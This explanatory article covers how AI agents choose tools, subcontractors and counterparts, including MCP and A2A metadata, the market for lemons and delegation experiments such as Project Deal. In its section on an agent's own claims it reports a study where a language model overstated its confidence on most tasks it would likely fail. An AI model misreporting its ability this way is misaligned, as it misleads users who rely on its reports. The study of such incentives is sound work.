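# AI agents that choose their own tools and counterparts: selection, trust and safety in deployed systems

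## What it means for an AI agent to choose its tools and counterparts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software as well as producing text. It may search a website, run code, send a message or pay a bill. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that learns from text to interpret and produce language. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Principals often give an agent a goal without naming the services it should use, so the agent chooses which program to call, which other agent should do part of the work and which seller to deal with. Through these choices, the agent can spend the principal's money and pass on the principal's data, and the principal may see little beyond the result.

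Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange to move the contents of a two-bedroom flat, including a piano, from Leeds to Bristol before the end of the month for at most £1,500. The price cap and the deadline are part of the agent's mandate, the stated limits within which it may act without asking. To do the job, the agent has to pick a price-comparison tool, find another agent that can plan the route, and bargain with a removal firm's agent.

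### Tools, subcontractors and counterparts

Economists and lawyers used the word "agent" for a representative long before programmers did. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) quotes the economist Stephen Ross, who in 1973 defined an agent as a party that "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for the other" in some domain of decisions. Applying this definition to a system means establishing whom it acts for. The household-move agent acts for the user and the removal firm's agent acts for the firm, even if both run on the same language model.

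A tool is a function or service that an agent can call and that has no principal of its own in the exchange. A price-comparison tool, for example, takes two postcodes and a volume and returns quotes. It may be offline, hold last year's prices or lack half the firms in Leeds. The agent can guard against these failures by ordinary means, such as checking a second source.

A subcontractor is a model or agent to which an agent hands part of its own task. The route planner works indirectly for the same user, but it has to interpret what it receives, so it can misjudge the task as well as fail at it. If the agent forgets to mention the piano, the planner may return a route for a van that is too small. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from a subroutine call because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, and needs a clear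 specification of roles and intent. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and decides which models, agents or tools do the parts. If the route planner passes the parking permits on to another agent, the result is a delegation chain. The paper warns that small mismatches of intent can pass down such a chain when each agent carries out any instruction that breaks no hard rule.

A counterpart is another agent that an agent deals with and that acts for a different principal. The removal firm's agent may understand the task perfectly and still quote £1,450 for a job the firm would have taken at £1,100. Greater competence in a counterpart does not help the user, and may cost the user money. Whether the agent is dealing with a tool or a counterpart also determines what it should disclose. A route planner works better with more information, but a removal firm's agent that learns of the user's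 £1,500 cap can use it to set a higher price. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their own users, though they can pursue a badly specified goal. They expect the situation to change once agents meet others that act for different people and have unknown objectives.

### Hard cases

Suppose the price-comparison tool has a language model behind its interface, which reads the inventory, estimates the volume and drops firms that look unsuitable. It looks like a database lookup from outside, but it is a subcontractor because it interprets the task. The technical standard a service uses does not reliably show which kind it is, since Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, notes that in practice the same server often takes on work as an agent and calls tools to do it. An agent that suspects a service is using judgement should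 supply a full brief and ask why any firms are missing. For a plain lookup, it only needs to check that the answer is complete and recent.

A shop's assistant that both informs and sells is harder to classify as a tool or a counterpart. The removal firm's agent, for example, can state the height of its vans and also recommend the premium insurance. It is a counterpart in both roles, because the firm decides which facts it volunteers and has the same interest in the sale throughout. An agent dealing with it need not distrust everything it states. The firm has good reason to be right about the height of a van, since a van that cannot take the piano brings a complaint and a refund. Selling an unnecessary insurance policy usually brings neither. The sensible amount of checking depends on what the firm would gain from a wrong answer.

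The route planner returns a route and also recommends a removal firm that pays it a fee for every booking. It serves the user when it plans the route, but its recommendation also serves the firm, so the agent has to treat it as a counterpart when choosing a firm. Letting a system change roles in the middle of a conversation makes the categories harder to apply, but giving each system one fixed label would be worse here. An agent that had labelled the planner a subcontractor would give it the spending cap, which might then reach the firm. A more basic problem in practice is that the agent has to know about the fee, and the two main standards for describing tools and agents have no regular field for it.

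### The five steps of a selection

Choosing a tool or counterpart starts with **discovery**. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and not yet a standard, uses the term for an agent's ability to find the right tool or other agent and learn enough about it to interact. Discovery can happen before a task begins, when the agent reads a configuration file, or during the task, when a need comes up and the agent queries a directory. With a configuration file, a developer has already made much of the choice.

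**Filtering** removes candidates that fail a hard condition, such as firms that do not carry pianos or have no van free this month. **Ranking** orders the rest by price, apparent quality and fit. The agent may also do the work itself, which is one of four options that Tomašev and colleagues describe. The others are to give the task to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, to an agent it has come to trust, or to a newcomer. Each option has its own expected cost and degree of confidence.

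**Commitment** is the point at which the agent calls the tool, hands over the task or books the firm. Some commitments are much more consequential than others. A request for prices costs almost nothing and can be repeated, whereas the agent can't recover a non-refundable deposit. **Checking** means comparing what came back with what the agent asked for, which is easier for some tasks than others. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability among the properties that should decide how much trust a delegation requires. The agent can test a route against a map in a second, but it can't find out whether a removal crew is careful with a piano until the day of the move.

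*VISAGENT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a voice system chooses agents on China Unicom's 114 hotline, which callers use for travel, hotels, healthcare and local services. Providers register their agents with a description, a domain label and an interface that the system can call. When a caller makes a request, a small router assigns it to a domain to narrow the candidates. A language model then picks one agent within that domain, using the request, the conversation, the registered descriptions and stored preferences, such as a preferred provider. For a travel request, the chosen agent collects the dates and makes the booking. If it reports failure, the request goes back to the router with the reason. The weakness of this design is that the agent reports on its own work, so if it books the wrong train and reports success, the error will pass unless the caller notices.

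Several parties can influence the outcome before the user learns of it. They include the user, the agent's developer, the platform the agent runs on, the supplier, and the operator of a registry, which is a directory that lists agents or tools so that others can find them.

| Step | In the household move | Who can steer it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent looks for removal firms | The registry decides whom to list; the developer decides where the agent looks; suppliers decide whether to register |
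| Filtering | It drops firms that cannot carry a piano | The user sets the mandate; the platform can exclude suppliers altogether |
| Ranking | It compares the remaining quotes | The developer picks the model and writes its instructions; suppliers write the descriptions it reads; the registry may set their order |
| Commitment | It books a firm and pays a deposit | The user can refuse, if the software asks; the platform can block the payment; the supplier can decline the job |
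| Checking | It compares invoice and delivery with the booking | The developer decides what the agent tests; the supplier provides much of the evidence; the user sees the piano |

Users influence the choice mostly through their initial instructions and their final approval. If the agent asks for approval of a single removal firm, the earlier steps have already eliminated every other firm, and refusing stops the booking but doesn't show the user what the alternatives were.

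### What came before language models

Most of this sequence is decades old. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published *The Contract Net Protocol*, a scheme for sharing tasks among processors in a distributed system. A processor with a task to give away, the manager, broadcasts a description of the task, the eligibility conditions, the required bid format and a deadline. Eligible processors bid, the manager awards the contract, and the winner reports back. A winner can also become a manager and pass on parts of the task. Smith's processors all served a common purpose, so none had a reason to exaggerate in its bid. Researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s then built common languages for software agents. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) names two, KQML and the language of the standards body FIPA, which defined message types such as inform, request and propose. FIPA's design also included a "directory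 facilitator", where agents registered their services and looked up those of others.

In 1997, Pattie Maes of MIT and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland publicly debated whether people should hand decisions to such software at all. Shneiderman favoured displays that people operate directly, because users can then predict what will happen, stay in control and feel responsible for the result. Maes replied that the tasks and information had become too much for one person to manage by hand, so users would have to delegate, though she agreed that they must be able to understand and control the agent. Both positions persist, and every approval prompt in a present-day agent is a compromise between them.

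Language models let agents make choices that no one has written rules for. In earlier simulations, Hoshino and colleagues recount, researchers had to write an agent's rules in advance, typically in if-then form, and the agent could not respond to events outside them. A directory search in that style works when both sides use the same vocabulary. A language model can read "we move pianos, harps and other awkward things" and conclude that the firm is a candidate, although no one has defined a category for harps. It can also start from "arrange my move" and work out that it needs a route planner. But the choice now depends on how the model interprets prose. Hoshino and colleagues point out that such agents behave probabilistically and that their behaviour may vary with the prompt, the context and the model. A supplier can also word its description to get itself chosen.

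### How MCP and A2A present the candidates

Two standards now carry much of this prose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the latest version is dated 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for agents to find and address one another. According to Ghumare, Google launched A2A in April 2025, version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the protocol moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, in August 2026.

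Under MCP, a server offers tools, and a client, the part of the agent's software that talks to servers, requests a list of them. The model selects a tool from the list, the client sends the call, and the result goes back to the model. According to the current specification's page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, and may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations. Metadata here means the name, description and input format that a tool or agent presents to an agent that is choosing. For the comparison tool, the metadata might be a name such as "compare_removals", a one-sentence description, and fields for two postcodes and a volume. The specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can discover and call them based on its own reading of the user's request. It recommends, but does not require,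 that a human always be able to deny a call.

Annotations are short hints about whether a tool only reads data, can destroy something, changes anything further when a call is repeated, or reaches outside systems. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), most of them help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change things. But the supplier writes the hints, so clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Names don't reliably identify tools either, since two servers may each have a tool named "search". Under the specification, clients should not use the server's name to tell such tools apart, because it need not be unique.

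A2A does the corresponding job for agents with an agent card, a file that gives an agent's name, skills and address. The agent publishes the card at a fixed path on its own web domain, and other agents can also get it from a registry or from their own configuration. The household-move agent sees the removal firm's card and later the state of the task, but not the model, tools or plan the firm's agent uses, because the protocol treats that agent as opaque. Ghumare observes that a routing agent reads the skills entry when it decides where to send work, which makes the example requests there "closer to product copy than to documentation".

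*A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists name, description, version, addresses, capabilities, input and output formats and skills as compulsory fields, and the provider and signature as optional. A removal firm's agent can therefore have a valid card that does not name the firm. Prakash adds that neither A2A nor MCP has a standard place for the underlying model, the quality of its work or its cost, and proposes a protocol that includes all three.

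His own experiments give only weak support to the idea that more fields lead to better choices. He had three small models share 30 tasks, and another model graded the answers out of ten. A router with the extra information scored 6.80, one that matched skill names scored 7.43 and a random pick scored 6.95, with no statistically significant difference between them. A random pick among three candidates finds the best one a third of the time, so the test was unlikely to show much. More notably, a model's summary of the answers was worse when they carried noisy confidence scores than when they carried none, so unverified information about quality can do harm even when nobody intends to deceive.

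As Ghumare explains in the second part of his guide, a signature on the card shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The client must still decide whether to give the work to the organisation behind the key. A fraudulent firm can also sign its card, so the client needs other evidence, such as reputation, to find out whom it is dealing with. The Linux Foundation, which took A2A over from Google, has described signed cards less carefully, as "cryptographic identity verification".

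Registries might supply some of that evidence, but A2A defines no standard registry, and each operator sets its own rules. Amazon's cloud service validates cards in its registry against the A2A schema, according to AWS's *A2aAgentCardDescriptor*, but this kind of check covers only the form of an entry, not whether a claim such as "we move pianos" is true. Public cards are also scarce. More than 150 organisations support A2A, by Ghumare's account, but when API Evangelist, a consultancy for software interfaces, probed every host in its large catalogue of interfaces, it found few cards. Its *The A2A Standard* (2026) counts 65 organisations that publish a card and ten whose card a client that follows the standard can read. The probe missed agents inside company networks and hosts outside the catalogue, so it does not measure how much A2A traffic there is. It does suggest that, for the household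 move, an agent searching the open web for removal firms' cards would find few or none, and would have to choose from a list that its developer or platform had drawn up.

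## How people choose an agent to act for them

The user chooses the household-move agent before it looks at any removal firms, and that choice is the bigger one. The user may find the agent in a directory, take the one that came with a phone or a subscription, or follow a colleague's advice. In each case, the developer knows far more about the agent than the user, who has a product page and perhaps the memory of a few earlier jobs. The developer has test results and records of failed jobs, and controls which model runs behind the product's name.

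### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described how sound goods can leave a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a car whose defects appear after the sale. Buyers can't tell which cars are sound, so they will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more sound cars leave the market.

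The same can happen with agents. Suppose a good agent is worth £20 a month to a user and costs £14 to run, while a bad one is worth £4 and costs £2. If a quarter of the agents on offer are bad and nobody can tell which, a user should be willing to pay up to £16, and developers of good agents stay in business. If half are bad, the figure drops to £12. Developers of good agents can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave or switch to a cheaper model, and users end up paying at most £4 for the bad agents that remain. Where the subscription price is fixed, the only visible sign may be that a cheaper model is running under the same name.

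Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality even after using it. A car's defects, by contrast, usually show up when it is driven. For example, if an agent pays £1,450 to have a user's piano moved to Bristol, and the firm would have done it for £1,100, the user sees that the piano arrived but has no sign that the agent overpaid.

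### When an unknown agent is worth using

A user who can't tell good agents from bad ones can still work out whether to use one at all. Let q be the share of bad agents, and let a_good and a_bad be the probabilities that a good and a bad agent get the task right. The user should delegate to an agent picked at random if its expected accuracy exceeds a_own, the user's own accuracy:

(1 − q) · a_good + q · a_bad > a_own

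Suppose a good agent has an accuracy of 0.9, a bad agent 0.5 and the user 0.7. If 30% of agents are bad, a randomly chosen agent is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so the user should delegate. If 60% are bad, the probability falls to 0.66 and the user should do the task alone. The tipping point is the accuracy gap between the good agent and the user divided by the gap between the good agent and the bad one. Here it is 0.2 / 0.4, so the user should delegate only if fewer than 50% of agents are bad. For a user with an accuracy of 0.6, the tipping point is 75%, so two users can rightly make different choices in the same market.

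The rule counts only correct answers, but people also hire help to save effort. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses a version that includes effort. In its model, the user always succeeds alone but spends effort worth e, the agent charges a fee c, and success is worth r. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. For a task worth £100 that would take £40 of the user's effort, and an agent that charges £10, the threshold is 0.7. A user who never fails should therefore accept an agent that fails a quarter of the time. The formula counts only the fee and the value of the task as losses from failure, so it sets the threshold too low for an agent that might also lose a deposit or damage a piano.

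### An experiment with good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how closely people follow this kind of reasoning. They recruited 330 people online and gave each thirty decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer alone or pass it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth ten pence, and a wrong one earned nothing.

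The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems. Participants didn't know how many were bad, only that the share stayed constant. After each round, they learned whether the answer had been right. The researchers refreshed the pool every round, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a high or low test score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a real product can do well on a benchmark and badly on new cases. Each of these six groups had 50 people. A further group of 30 had full information about one good system and nine bad ones. They also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

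The expected accuracies below follow from the design. The last column combines the participants who saw names only with those who saw scores.

| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems among the high scorers | Expected accuracy of a random pick | Expected accuracy of a high scorer | Share of decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 67.5% | 81% | about 60% |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 45% | 65% | about 48% |
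| 9 | 1 of 4 | 22.5% | 34% | about 33% |

With three bad systems, someone who is right 55% of the time should delegate every decision, yet participants kept about four in ten for themselves. With nine bad systems, the same person should delegate none, but participants still delegated a third. They delegated less when there were more bad systems, but adjusted far too little. Their estimates of how common bad systems were showed the same pattern, too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of feedback barely corrected this.

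The scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated in any pool, even the one with six bad systems, where a score should change the decision because a random pick does worse than a person and a high scorer does better. But they helped people choose better systems when they did delegate. By the regression estimates, the scores cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 90% with three bad systems in the pool, 60% with six and 55% with nine. Earnings rose by 36 coins per ten decisions with three bad systems and by 24 with six, or roughly one more correct answer. With nine, the gain was only 8 coins, which could easily be chance and makes sense because three out of four high scorers in that pool were bad.

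Full information raised earnings much more, by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with names only. Even so, participants who could see which system was right 90% of the time delegated only 58% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the session, or about five correct answers out of thirty. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not measure them. Some people may want advice rather than a replacement, but the experiment only let them choose whether to delegate.

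The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, because the researchers fixed the prices and the set of sellers, so good sellers could not leave. The bad systems did much worse than a coin toss on a question with two possible answers, so choosing well mattered more than it would among most real products. However, participants had the advantage of prompt, reliable feedback on every decision, which users of real agents rarely get.

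### Project Deal

People get no such quick feedback when an agent bargains for them, because nobody learns what a better agent would have achieved. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes the results. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted the agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

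Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

Opus did better on most measures. In the mixed markets, a participant completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once with each model as the seller's agent, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its principal roughly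 an eighth of the price on either side of a deal. Both estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

Participants then saw their results from all four markets and rated them, without knowing which markets mixed the two models. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly but not significantly higher with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

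Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the data support a more cautious reading. Seventeen of 28 participants preferred Opus, as expected, but in a group this small at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness ratings are also a poor measure of an agent's skill, because a seller can reasonably think $38 is a fair price for a broken bike without knowing that another agent could have got $65. Still, an ordinary user, who sees only one set of results, would presumably find the difference harder to spot than these participants, who could compare four side by side.

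The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to take part and were trading with colleagues, and both models were Anthropic's own. Anthropic assigned the agents at random, so the experiment provides no evidence on which agent people would have chosen. It does give a fairly good estimate of what a weaker agent costs its user in a friendly market, and some evidence on whether people notice that cost.

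### Whether competition removes weak agents

Akerlof's buyer buys one car, but people use an agent repeatedly and can leave one that serves them badly. This can give developers a reason to improve weak agents, but only if users notice a bad result, blame the agent and switch to another. A user who notices that their agent sold a bike for too little, but blames the buyer, will stay with the same agent.

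The evidence that people notice when an agent serves them badly is weak. In Project Deal, many people apparently couldn't tell which results came from the better agent. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants knew whether each answer was right but still misjudged how many systems were bad. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people are also poor at predicting which agent will suit them. They built two agents for each of 267 people, both on Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's past choices between lotteries, and the other received instructions the person had written. The first correctly predicted 74% of the person's later choices and the second 71%. When participants had to pick one of the two to decide for them, they did not pick the one that did better significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. However, the average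 difference between the agents was small, and participants picked before either had done anything, so the study is better evidence about choosing in advance than about noticing a bad result afterwards.

Even users who notice a bad result may have trouble assigning blame. A low price in Project Deal could have come from the item, the buyer, the seller's own asking price or the instructions. Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on what they got once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. A disappointed user who rewrote the instructions would probably have been fixing the wrong thing. In the experiment with ten systems, it was obvious which system had failed, but that system was gone by the next round, so participants could only lower their opinion of the whole pool.

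People also seem to spread blame this way outside such artificial pools. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy only about half as much as the evidence warranted. They also carried those beliefs into the next task. Someone who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. If people respond to agents the same way, a bad agent drives customers away from good agents as well as from itself, and the market moves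 in the direction Akerlof described.

People seem to do better at the last step, switching. In Ellis and Huang's study, most participants picked the agent they believed was better. When someone presents the choice, people act on their beliefs about agents, so their mistakes come mainly from those beliefs. But outside an experiment, users have to look for the choice themselves.

Competition could still work without every user paying attention. A relocation company that books 500 moves a year can try several agents on similar jobs and compare the invoices. If the developer sells everyone the same agent, the company's comparisons also protect household users. Households lose that protection if large customers get a stronger model. The case for competition also depends on people being able to use an agent for months and then leave it, which neither experiment allowed.

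### Defaults, model pickers and agent stores

The clearest public figures on switching concern models within one product. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had long offered a model picker, a menu for choosing a model. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, software that chooses between models automatically. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported a rise in the use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He said the share of users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign that few people had used the old picker to move up from the default model, GPT-4o.

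The Plus figure is more informative, because low use among free users may partly reflect limits on what they could select. On a typical day, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers, who were paying for the service, did not use a reasoning model. Some did not need one, since a quick answer is enough for many questions. But the threefold rise after the router arrived suggests that many had never changed the setting.

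Many users disliked the router, and OpenAI soon restored some manual control, with modes named Auto, Fast and Thinking. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, Altman expected that "most users will want Auto". In December 2025 the company removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes this model as the fastest and cheapest in its series, and connects the change to a tension between powerful but slow models and users who mostly don't want to wait. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* calls the change a cost-saving measure and infers that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not to check which model they had. The change gave a very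 large number of people a different model, and most of them had no part in the decision.

By March 2026, paying ChatGPT users had a shorter menu of Instant, Thinking and Pro, according to a copy of OpenAI's release note in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Automatic switching had moved to a settings page. A menu like this is easier to understand than a list of version numbers because it shows roughly how long a model will think, but it doesn't show how often the model is right on the user's kind of task.

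Choosing an agent from a store or directory is harder, because the entries differ in purpose as well as quality. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) collected 102 products marketed as agents, many from directories such as AI Agents Directory and Product Hunt. They sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and research or advice. Some products did not clearly act on the user's behalf, so the word "agent" in a listing is an unreliable guide to whether a product does.

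Shome and colleagues then watched 31 people who were new to agents try two of the products, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday. The researchers kept the tasks simple, and most participants completed them and were generally impressed. One recurring problem was that the agents "presume trust without establishing credibility". The researchers assigned each person an agent, so the study doesn't show what people look for when they browse a store themselves. There is little evidence on that, and the figures from ChatGPT suggest that many people would never browse one.

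### Ratings, tests and an agent's own claims

If users can't judge agents well themselves, perhaps they can rely on someone else's judgment. User ratings are the cheapest option, but they still depend on what those same users notice. A star rating based on the fairness scores in Project Deal would have rated Opus and Haiku equally. Ratings that agents give one another avoid this weakness, but anyone who can create many agents can produce fake ratings.

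An agent could also tell its user how likely it is to succeed at a task. Arghal and colleagues studied this in a game where the agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. They proved that honest reporting is not a stable outcome in the two-round version of the game. A user who believes every report will attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent loses little by exaggerating. The user also learns nothing about tasks the agent isn't given, so an agent can even have a reason to understate its confidence and avoid a visible failure.

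The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was told it would probably fail. They estimated that this behaviour destroyed 68% of what users could have gained from delegating. Even a suspicious user could not have avoided most of that loss, because the reports no longer contained enough information to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The result comes from a game with a fee for every delegation, and a product with a flat subscription would give its agent a different incentive, but it is still a good reason not to substitute an agent's own estimate for a track record.

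Independent tests look more promising. Project Deal was one such test. It ran the same people's goods through both models, which no single user could have done, and found a difference in quality that its participants mostly could not see. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people used test scores when they had them, even incomplete ones, but incomplete scores did little good once nearly all the systems were bad. Developers have an incentive to publish the tests on which they do well, so Erlei and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure in a standard format that is hard to game.

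The choice of test cases also matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants who saw demonstrations chosen to show the differences between versions of an agent ended up with better final agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for participants who saw random demonstrations and 8.11 for a control group. Among participants who saw the selected demonstrations, those who chose to delegate had better agents than those who didn't. For removals, a test of this kind would skip the easy jobs that every agent handles and use awkward ones, such as a piano on the third floor or a quote that leaves out insurance.

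Somebody has to pay for such tests and keep repeating them. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT selects its models at least three times between August 2025 and March 2026, so a score from before one of those changes might be for a model that the user no longer gets.

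## How much of the decision people hand over

A user who has chosen an agent still has to settle how much of each decision to leave to it. For the household move, the agent could recommend a removal firm and wait for the user to book. It could let the user pick a firm and then point out that the quote leaves out insurance. Or it could book a firm without asking and tell the user afterwards.

### Advisor, coach and delegate

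Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, distinguish three arrangements: advisor, coach and delegate. An advisor proposes and the person decides. A coach criticises the person's proposal, and the person decides whether to change it. A delegate decides and acts without asking. Most chatbots work as advisors, while products that act without step-by-step approval, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, are delegates.

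Engineers graded how much of a decision people hand over to machines long before language models existed. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out ten levels of automation. Sheridan published a widely used version of the scale with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | Matching arrangement |
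|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person acts alone |
| 2–3 | Lists all the options, or narrows them to a few | A search or comparison page |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisor |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Advisor with a "confirm" button |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Delegate |
| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the person only on request, at its own discretion, or never | A delegate that the person can barely follow |

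The coach does not fit neatly on this scale, because from level 2 upwards the computer supplies the options. In the 2000 version, one system can also work at different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. The household-move agent might collect quotes without asking anyone (level 7) but wait for approval before it pays a deposit (level 5).

### A bargaining game with all three

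Zhu and colleagues recruited 324 people online and put them in groups of three. Their results cover the 243 people in the 81 groups whose members all finished. Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players keep the value they have gained, called their surplus. The researchers express a group's surplus as a share of the most it could have gained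 with full information and no player worse off.

The same system, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played all three roles, so the advisor was as capable as the delegate. Players could ignore the system on any turn, and nobody could see whether an opponent's offer came from it. The instructions did not describe how well it bargained.

When the researchers asked which kind of help people wanted in another game, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Usage differed less during the games. Players with access to the delegate used it for 48.5% of their proposals, compared with 54.9% for the advisor and 43.4% for the coach. Many people who would not have chosen a delegate evidently used one when it was available.

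In the earlier study by Qian and colleagues, groups without AI reached 53.7% of the maximum surplus. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.033). It was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10), although the abstract still describes it as significant.

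The comparison is also weakened because everyone in the newer study had access to AI. Zhu and colleagues say both studies paid $10 plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4. Differences in pay or participants could explain some of the 8-point gap.

Players who had access to the delegate but never used it to make an offer earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier study. If the delegates caused this, they were creating better trades for everyone, including people who bargained by hand. But the result fell just short of significance even before correction (p = 0.054), and these players had chosen not to delegate, so they may simply have been better at the game. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that advisor games had about as many good AI-assisted trades, yet players in those games who didn't use the advisor gained nothing.

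### How an edit can lower the joint gain

Suppose Ann values blue chips at $0.20 each and Ben values them at $0.90. Each blue chip Ann gives Ben creates $0.70 of joint surplus. The green chips he gives in return only divide that surplus, since both value them at $0.50. The advisor recommends that Ann offer eight blue chips for eight green ones. She might cut the trade to five for five because it feels safer, or seek better terms by offering only six blue chips for the eight green ones.

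| Offer | Ann gains | Ben gains | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blue for 8 green (the advisor's) | $2.40 | $3.20 | $5.60 |
| 5 blue for 5 green | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 6 blue for 8 green | $2.80 | $1.40 | $4.20 |

The smaller trade costs both of them money. The tougher trade lowers the joint surplus but leaves Ann 40 cents better off if somebody accepts. If the other two players take any offer that profits them, the tougher trade cuts the chance that at least one accepts from about 80% to 60%. Ann's expected gain then drops from $1.93 to $1.69, so the edit is a mistake unless she has reason to think Ben is keen on blue.

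In the experiment, players edited 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor. About half of these edits made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger, and the average change was less than one chip. The coach had less influence, as only 30.5% of players changed an offer after its feedback, and players kept their first decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

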